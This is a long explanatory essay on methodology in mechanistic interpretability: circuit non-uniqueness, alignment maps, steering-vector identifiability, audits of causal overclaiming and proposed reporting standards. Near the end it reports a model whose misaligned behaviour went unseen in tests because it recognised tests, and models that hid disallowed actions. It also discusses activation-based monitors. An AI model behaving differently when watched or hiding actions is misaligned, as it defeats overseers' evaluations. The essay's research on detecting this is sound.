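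Language models show signs of the same problem. The later-year circuits in Llama, for example, matched the model about equally often but shared few edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" only for faithful circuits that overlap so little, which are more troubling than circuits that differ by one edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that different templates for the Mary and John task produce different families of circuits, and that Llama-2 7B writes the answer through several parallel pathways when it reasons step by step.

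Parallel pathways can be parts of one explanation rather than rivals. In the low-threshold refusal model, either signal alone gave a circuit that was faithful but incomplete. Some of the multiplicity therefore comes from testing for faithfulness but not completeness. Mixed data is another source. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the standard methods return one circuit per dataset without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way.

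### A map that can match any algorithm

To find an algorithm's variables in a network, researchers often use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts an activation into another list of numbers of the same length. They perform an interchange on the new numbers and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, with perfect interchange accuracy, under five assumptions:

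1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as pieces of text do.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The map works much like a lookup table. Suppose it converts the activation for one input into (0, p) and the activation for another into (1, q), where the first number stands for the algorithm's variable. Replacing the 0 with 1 gives (1, p), which matches no ordinary activation, so the map can convert (1, p) back into any activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. If it does this for every pair of inputs, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only supplies outputs. Hewitt and Liang pointed out a similar fault in flexible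 probes.

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on the Mary and John task, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, because these models violate its fifth assumption. But for one algorithm on a different task, no map they tried did better than about 50%, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

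Two results suggest ways to tell a useful map from a lookup table. In a 410-million-parameter model, a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

### Does it help to allow only linear maps?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the approach by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that, if any map is allowed, such a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. They think linear maps may be more likely to do this, partly because later parts of a network can easily use linearly readable information. The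 failure on new names supports their argument, because a lookup table has no entries for them.

Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The altered model behaves exactly like the original on every input. Suppose that this neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that a second number makes the verb plural when it is positive and equals −1 for both. The experimenter patches along an equal mixture of the two numbers, from the woman sentence into the man sentence:

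(−3, −1) → (0, 2)

The second number is now positive, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test suggests that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, even though the gender neuron controls nothing. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues is similar, but here the model normally uses the direction that changes the verb, and that direction represents a different concept.

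Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions in this way if one direction separates the inputs widely enough and the other steers the output. Under stricter conditions, rotations can do it too. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and used gender to change whether the verb was singular or plural. The effect also appeared on held-out sentences, so testing on new prompts does not rule out this kind of error.

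Their other case involves a more plausible variable. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one into the tens column. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found two dimensions that changed the tens digit as predicted. However, removing both dimensions only lowered addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. They also used the signal that separates carrying from not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

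The removal test is a new kind of intervention, in the sense used for the chain and the fork, and it gives good evidence against the carry explanation. The evidence is not conclusive because other components may have compensated for the removal, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The model might also store the carry in a form that no linear map can find. Restricting the maps is worthwhile because it excludes lookup tables, but it is also an assumption about how the network stores information.

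### Steering vectors with the same effect

Steering has a simpler version of the problem. If a model's score is h₁ + h₂, adding (1, 0) to the activation has the same effect as adding (0, 1), so the effect on the score cannot reveal which vector stands for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this argument. For weak steering,

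change in logits ≈ α × Jv

where α is the strength, v is the steering vector and J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each number in the activation. If later layers ignore some other vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits, as with the harmless edits described earlier. Any multiple of v₀ also works, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. The proof covers only this linear approximation, and it requires a v₀ that later layers ignore on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not confirm that real models have one. They measured how many directions the activations vary in, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, but a direction in which activations rarely vary can still affect the output when someone pushes along it.

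Their experiments added random vectors perpendicular to v and used classifiers to score the resulting text for five traits, such as formality and politeness. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed from those for v alone by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2. This is weak evidence of equivalence because each combined vector still contains all of v, and random directions seldom affect any particular trait. The scores would probably have stayed similar even if only one direction controlled the trait.

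In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards formality moved the logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the second movement was always smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if every direction affected the logits. The five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

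Another comparison used vectors extracted by two different methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but their trait scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors may have worked equally well, or neither may have had much effect. The experiments therefore show that a trait score is too coarse to single out one vector. The full logits distinguished vectors that the classifiers could not, so a finer measurement can shrink an equivalence class just as a new intervention can.

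### Who chooses the variables?

Causal inference begins after someone has defined the variables. The question of whether obesity shortens lives has no single answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change, because diet, surgery and illness all reduce weight but affect survival differently. The claim that an attention head makes a model truthful is similarly underspecified. "Truthful" could mean that the model's statements match the facts or that they match what the model would say in other contexts, and each definition gives different labels and perhaps a different head. On this view, every causal variable is a subjective choice that no later calculation can validate.

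*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example that shows why experiments may not settle the choice. In terms of the earlier refusal example, one person could describe each request by harm, h, and hostile tone, t, both 0 or 1. Another could use t and a mismatch variable, m, which is 1 when h and t differ and 0 otherwise. Each description can be worked out from the other, so they contain the same information. But setting h to 0 and leaving t alone in the first description means setting m equal to t in the second, so an edit that sets a variable to a fixed value in the first depends on the current state in the second. Both descriptions predict the same responses to every edit, and they differ only in which edits count as changing one variable.

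One remedy is to define each variable in ordinary language, have people check a sample of the labelled texts, and publish the labelling procedure with the results. Other researchers can then see what "truthful" meant and dispute it. This makes the choice reproducible, but it doesn't show that the model uses the variable. The objection also applies only to the names and boundaries of variables, because setting an activation to given values has the same effect on the output whatever anyone calls it.

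### What causal representation learning can recover

Joshi and colleagues prefer to state in advance which concepts a method can recover from the data. In causal representation learning, researchers assume that underlying variables produced the observations, and look for conditions under which a method must recover those variables. The guarantee usually doesn't cover the variables' order or scale.

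Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Suppose that changing the sentiment of a text moves its activation by s and changing its topic moves it by t. If every pair changes both, the data contain only the sum, and for any vector d,

s + t = (s + d) + (t − d)

The sum could therefore be divided between sentiment and topic in any way. If some pairs change only the sentiment, those pairs give s, and subtracting s from the sum gives t. In practice, the method has to infer which concepts changed in each pair, so it needs further assumptions.

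This reply is the most explicit of the three about what could go wrong, because a researcher can check whether a dataset contains pairs that differ only in sentiment. The guarantee holds only if its assumptions hold for real text and activations, which is much harder to check. Someone also has to name the recovered directions. Even a perfectly recovered sentiment direction may have no effect on the behaviour under study, so the researcher still has to intervene.

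### Claiming only what the explanations share

A researcher can also accept that several explanations fit and report only what they have in common. In the opening example, that would mean saying that *b* controls refusal and leaving open what *a* does. Zaghw and colleagues prove a version of this for concepts that a network stores in blocks of several numbers. Suppose two models both represent an object's position with two numbers, but one model's axes are rotated. Setting both numbers means the same thing in each model once the values are translated, but setting only the first does not. Zaghw and colleagues show that recoding numbers within blocks and rearranging the numbers' positions preserves every causal account built on whole blocks, provided the researcher tracks which numbers belong to which concept. Any other invertible recoding breaks at least one such account. The proof is general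 but takes the blocks as given, and the supporting experiment is small and uses synthetic data.

This approach is safe, but it can leave little to report. The explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for the XOR network may have nothing in common beyond computing XOR. For a language model, nobody can list the whole class of explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even one circuit and one simplified version of it can have many alignment maps between them.

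The remaining ambiguity matters when the explanations predict different results for an intervention someone plans to make. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, so physicists can use whichever is convenient. The chain and the fork predict different results when someone edits *a*, so an engineer who plans to edit *a* has to find out which is right.

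### What could count as a causal proof?

Rerunning a prompt with an activation changed gives the exact effect of that intervention on that prompt, and averaging over a fixed list of prompts adds no sampling error. Every explanation still in the equivalence class must match these results, because a single wrong prediction would exclude it.

In a very small network, an experimenter can test every combination of interventions. In the opening example, each of the two signals can run normally or be set to 0 or 1, which gives nine combinations and 18 runs for the two kinds of request. Recording both signals in those runs is enough to determine whether the circuit is a chain or a fork. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, ways to choose which heads to ablate on a single prompt, which is too many to test even though each result is easy to compute.

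Even a complete set of interventions would not decide between describing a request by harm and tone or by mismatch and tone. A researcher can therefore prove that setting an activation to a particular value makes the model answer a particular prompt, but the claim that a component detects harm also depends on a definition of harm, a set of permitted maps and a range of prompts. If the researcher fixes these beforehand, interventions can refute the claim. If the claim survives, so does every other description that predicts the same results.

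## How should a partial or limited result be reported?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct, but that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

Most interpretability results hold over a limited range or account for only part of an effect. If researchers call such a result "the mechanism", readers cannot tell which of these limits apply.

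### What two audits found

Joshi and colleagues give the details of their audit in an appendix. They placed each claim on Pearl's hierarchy twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. "Correlates with" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. With the levels numbered 1 to 3,

gap = level of the wording − level of the method (or 0 if this is negative)

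A paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" plural nouns has a gap of 3 − 1 = 2.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval 44% to 63%). The figure drops to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" count as convention. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

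Language models scored the claims, with some human checks. When seven models scored the same claims from identical instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about wording also fell below the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The instructions treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", so the audit measures how a hurried reader might understand a claim, whatever its authors meant. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

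*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches a few heads usually assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu picked ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

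Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no such section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not show a section in the main text. The coders agreed on only 57% of papers about how far the authors had disclosed their assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

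Some of the codes for the original ten papers are also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for the Mary and John paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported finding some.

The audits are decent evidence that strong verbs are common and that authors rarely list their assumptions in one place, but neither audit gives a reliable rate for the whole field.

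### Three proposed standards

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose five things, and Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that matches verbs to evidence. Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, grades each claim by the evidence for it. In the table, an identification strategy is the argument that connects the evidence to the causal claim.

| | Lin and Liu | Joshi and colleagues | Mechanistic Validity |
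|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Say in the abstract whether it is causal, and name the identification strategy | State the level of the method and the level of the claim | Assign a grade |
| Assumptions and alternatives | Number the assumptions and give reasons and evidence for each | List the explanations that remain possible | Name the strongest and weakest evidence |
| Robustness | Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it | List what the experiment varied, such as templates or seeds | Replicate across templates, ablation methods or seeds for the higher grades |
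| Limits | Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails | Say where the claim applies and where it stops | State the model, the task and the next missing piece of evidence |

There are five grades, which Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page defines roughly as follows:

| Grade | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing random components does |
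| Mechanistically supported | The component also reproduces the behaviour when the rest is ablated, and affects it much more than unrelated behaviours |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated | The account is complete within a stated scope and has made a successful new prediction |

A claim is "underdetermined" if several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. The weakest kind of evidence sets the grade, so an impressive ablation cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires a partial verdict to list the kinds of evidence that nobody has addressed. This makes it harder for later papers to overstate the claim when they cite it.

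All three standards require authors to limit their claims to what they tested, and none accepts a single high score as proof of a mechanism. They differ on when authors may use some of the field's most common words. In Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, an ablation that beats a random control establishes that a component is "necessary". Joshi and colleagues count the same inference as a one-level overclaim, because another route might have produced the behaviour. Authors can avoid the dispute by describing the operation and its result, for example "replacing these heads' outputs with averages lowered the logit difference by 2".

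Joshi and colleagues also classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, but their scoring guide puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level. A researcher could therefore follow the checklist and still fail the audit. "Is decodable from" is safer for a probe result.

After a successful ablation, authors can say that a component carries information the behaviour depends on. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* page compares a component to a wire, since cutting a wire stops the signal even though the wire did not compute it. To say that the component computes the information, authors also have to show what input it receives and how it transforms that input.

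A single grade such as "causally suggestive" combines how much of an effect a component carries with how well researchers have established this, and readers need to know both. A direction that reliably carries 30% of an effect cannot reproduce the whole behaviour, so it may stay at "causally suggestive" however good the evidence becomes. A poorly measured direction that might carry anything from 5% to 90% could get the same grade.

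A grade can mislead. A sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* rates three name mover heads as necessary and sufficient for the Mary and John task, citing 87% recovery. But Wang and colleagues got 87% from the full circuit of 26 heads, and removing those three heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. The grade can also change with the ablation method. According to the same page, the circuit's recovery falls below 50% when researchers replace activations outside the circuit with resampled ones.

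The Mechanistic Validity framework is also inconsistent about whether any work has reached "validated". Its *The Five Validity Types* page states that no published paper has, while its verdicts page gives a small network trained on modular addition as an example.

### "Runs through" instead of "is mediated by"

Mazaheri (2026) words a partial result with unusual care in *Gathered, Not Admitted*. In the main experiments, Qwen3.6-27B is given a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages, such as W for Finnish and K for Japanese, followed by a passage in one of them. The model has to give the letter for the passage's language without being told which language it is.

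Mazaheri replaced activations at the end of the prompt with activations from a donor prompt, which had a passage in another language and a different table. Suppose the original passage is Japanese and the donor's is Finnish. If the patch transfers the language, the model should look up Finnish in the original table and answer W. It could not have copied W from the donor, because that letter was not in the donor's prompt. The effect is

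effect = rate of the predicted letter − average rate of the other wrong letters

At layers 39 to 45, the effect was 23 to 40 percentage points, depending on the layer and on how Mazaheri paired the prompts.

The patch carries over everything in the donor's activations, so Mazaheri removed one direction to see how much of the effect would disappear. This direction links the name of the donor's language to the model's output. Mazaheri computed it from the model's weights and an averaged map between layers, without fitting it to the answers. Removing it lowered the effect by 11 to 19 points at layer 39 and by 8 to 15 points at layer 42. This was 19% to 46% of the effect, so at least 54% remained.

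In one control, removing a random direction, scaled to take away exactly as much of the activation, changed the effect by at most about 1 point. In another, removing the directions for other languages changed it by less than 2 points on average. The loss is therefore unlikely to come from the size of the edit or from a general disturbance of language information.

Because at least half of the effect did not depend on the direction, Mazaheri writes that the behaviour "runs through" the direction, not that it "is mediated by" the language variable. This caution is right, but "runs through" is not much clearer by itself. The paper's summary of its contributions uses the phrase without the percentage, so a reader who stops there could easily think that the whole effect depends on the direction. It would be clearer to write that between 19% and 46% of the effect depended on this direction.

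Mazaheri also reports how much the results depend on the choice of donors. On a second task, tracking objects as they swapped places, 15 to 23 of 42 components had a significant effect under each of four pairings, but only 14 had one under all four. Mazaheri identifies the experiments that used only one pairing and gives the model's accuracy beside each effect. By layer 48, accuracy had fallen from 92% to about 19%, so Mazaheri does not interpret the effect there as a transfer of the language.

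### A reporting pattern

A report of an intervention should cover seven things:

1. **Inputs:** the model, the prompts, how many there were and where they came from.
2. **Intervention:** the component, layer and token positions, what replaced the activation, and every strength tested.
3. **Effect:** the outcome measure, its value before and after, and an interval.
4. **Share and remainder:** how much of the total effect the component carries and how much is left without it, in original units as well as percentages.
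5. **Control:** what the same procedure does without the information of interest, and how large its edits were.
6. **Held-out data:** which prompts or models played no part in building the hypothesis or choosing the settings.
7. **Untested cases:** the inputs, interventions and rival explanations that the experiment did not cover.

A report should name its outcome measure because different measures can give very different results. In one of Mazaheri's comparisons, three components changed how visible the donor's language was in the activations by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the model's preference for the donor's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

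Authors should also include results that did not hold up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends repeating a method with several random seeds and reporting the fragile findings alongside the robust ones. Someone who wants to build on a circuit can then see which heads appeared with every seed.

### Three claims rewritten

The following overclaims are invented, but the numbers for the probe and the mediation result come from experiments described earlier. Jalal-Kamali's probe might tempt someone to write, "By layer 36, Llama-3.3-70B has decided whether to ask a clarifying question." The evidence supports this:

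A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask a clarifying question on 100 requests that conflict mildly with values learned in training. From layer 36 onwards, its balanced accuracy on requests it was not trained on was 83% to 87%, with a margin of about 7 points, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The same kind of probe reached 72% on a much smaller model that had written none of the responses, so much of the accuracy may come from the prompts. The probe does not test whether Llama uses the information.

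The 7-point margin is an approximation that assumes the requests are independent. Probing changes nothing in the model, so it can't measure how much of an effect is mediated and how much is not.

For partial mediation, take the direction that Aamir and Bin Adil removed from Qwen2.5-7B. An overclaim would be, "A single direction mediates giving in to the user." A better version is:

When users objected to correct trivia answers, Qwen2.5-7B switched to a wrong answer in 17.8% of cases. Removing one direction at every layer lowered this to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), on questions not used to fit the direction. The removal prevented about 27% of the switches. The researchers did not compare it with removing a shuffled-label direction in the same model, so part of the fall may come from the removal procedure itself.

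Treating the original rate as fixed gives an interval of about 7% to 47% for the share, so reporting "about a quarter" without that interval would suggest more precision than the data allow.

The steering example uses made-up numbers. The overclaim is, "This direction controls refusal." The experiment behind it found an effect only at moderate strengths:

> On 200 harmful requests from one dataset, adding the direction at layer 20 raised refusals from 12% to 58% at strength 2 (46 points, 95% interval 38 to 54) and to 70% at strength 4 (58 points, 50 to 66). Directions of the same length, fitted to shuffled labels, raised refusals by at most 5 points. At strength 8, 130 answers were incoherent, so the refusal rate there does not show whether the direction still works. The researchers chose the layer using separate requests. They did not test other languages, long conversations or the effect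 of removing the direction.

These versions are too long for an abstract, but a short sentence can keep the most important limits: "Removing one direction lowered capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B from 17.8% to 13.0%."

### Would the norms produce better research or more boilerplate?

Running controls and testing several intervention strengths takes computing time, and writing up the limits takes space. Lin and Liu concede that authors might fill an assumptions section with stock phrases. They want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, but their own coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions at all, so reviewers would probably disagree too.

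Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They propose minimal requirements that researchers can revise, along with a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that do not fit in a paper. One precedent they cite is a biology standard that lists the minimum information others need to interpret and reproduce a gene-expression experiment.

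That precedent suggests asking for facts about the experiment before statements of principle. "We assume that patching isolates the pathway" can go into any paper unchanged. The ablation method, the tested strengths and the result of the control differ between experiments, and readers can check them against the code. The list of untested cases can still be boilerplate, because authors can always write that they did not test other models.

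Lin and Liu rely on the precedent of econometrics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. A direct test in interpretability would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of readers the original abstracts and another group rewritten ones, then ask both to predict the results of follow-up experiments. If the second group did no better, the extra work would be hard to justify.

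A more basic objection is that much of interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of mechanisms. Lin and Liu reply that their norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so an engineer can simply describe what a tool does.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the practical case in more detail in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from reverse-engineering networks completely and now judges its work by measurable proxy tasks, chosen because success on them would be a sign of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

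Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could show that the 0% was misleading without a full account of how the model recognises a test.

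They still needed some causal evidence. The 8% reflects how the model behaves when it is less aware of being tested only if the steering did not cause misaligned behaviour in some other way. Steering with comparison vectors of the same length would help to check this. It matters much less whether the vector is the model's only representation of being tested.

Nanda and colleagues predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but found that this was mostly false. They regret spending much of 2024 on measures such as reconstruction error, from which they learned little about whether the method was useful.

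Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and saying that it does is a claim about range. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the pragmatic approach, also warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it may drift from the goal. So although pragmatic researchers can leave out claims about the model's own mechanism, they still need controls, held-out tests and a stated range.

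### Which claims does a safety decision need?

Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, but the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

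Different decisions need different claims:

| Decision | Claim it needs |
|---|---|
| Send suspicious actions to a human reviewer | How often the monitor is right on current traffic |
| Suppress a behaviour by editing activations | The effect, the remainder and the side effects on the inputs the model will meet |
| Explain why a model took a harmful action | What changes in that same case when one possible cause changes |
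| Rule out a harmful behaviour | That no route through the model produces it under the stated conditions |

A monitor can rely on a correlation, but its accuracy on a balanced test set is not enough to judge it. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million actions, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alarms people can review.

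Practical work still needs causal claims. Lindsey gives investigations of unwanted behaviour as another reason for the shift towards practical work, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what drove the model's decision, and a probe alone cannot establish that. They would need to rerun the case with the suspected cause changed and report how often the action still occurred.

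Ruling out a behaviour is the hardest conclusion to support, because anything an intervention leaves unexplained counts against it. Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-7B may be worthwhile for a developer who wants fewer wrong answers, but it would not justify promising that the model no longer gives in to users, since it still did so in 13% of cases.
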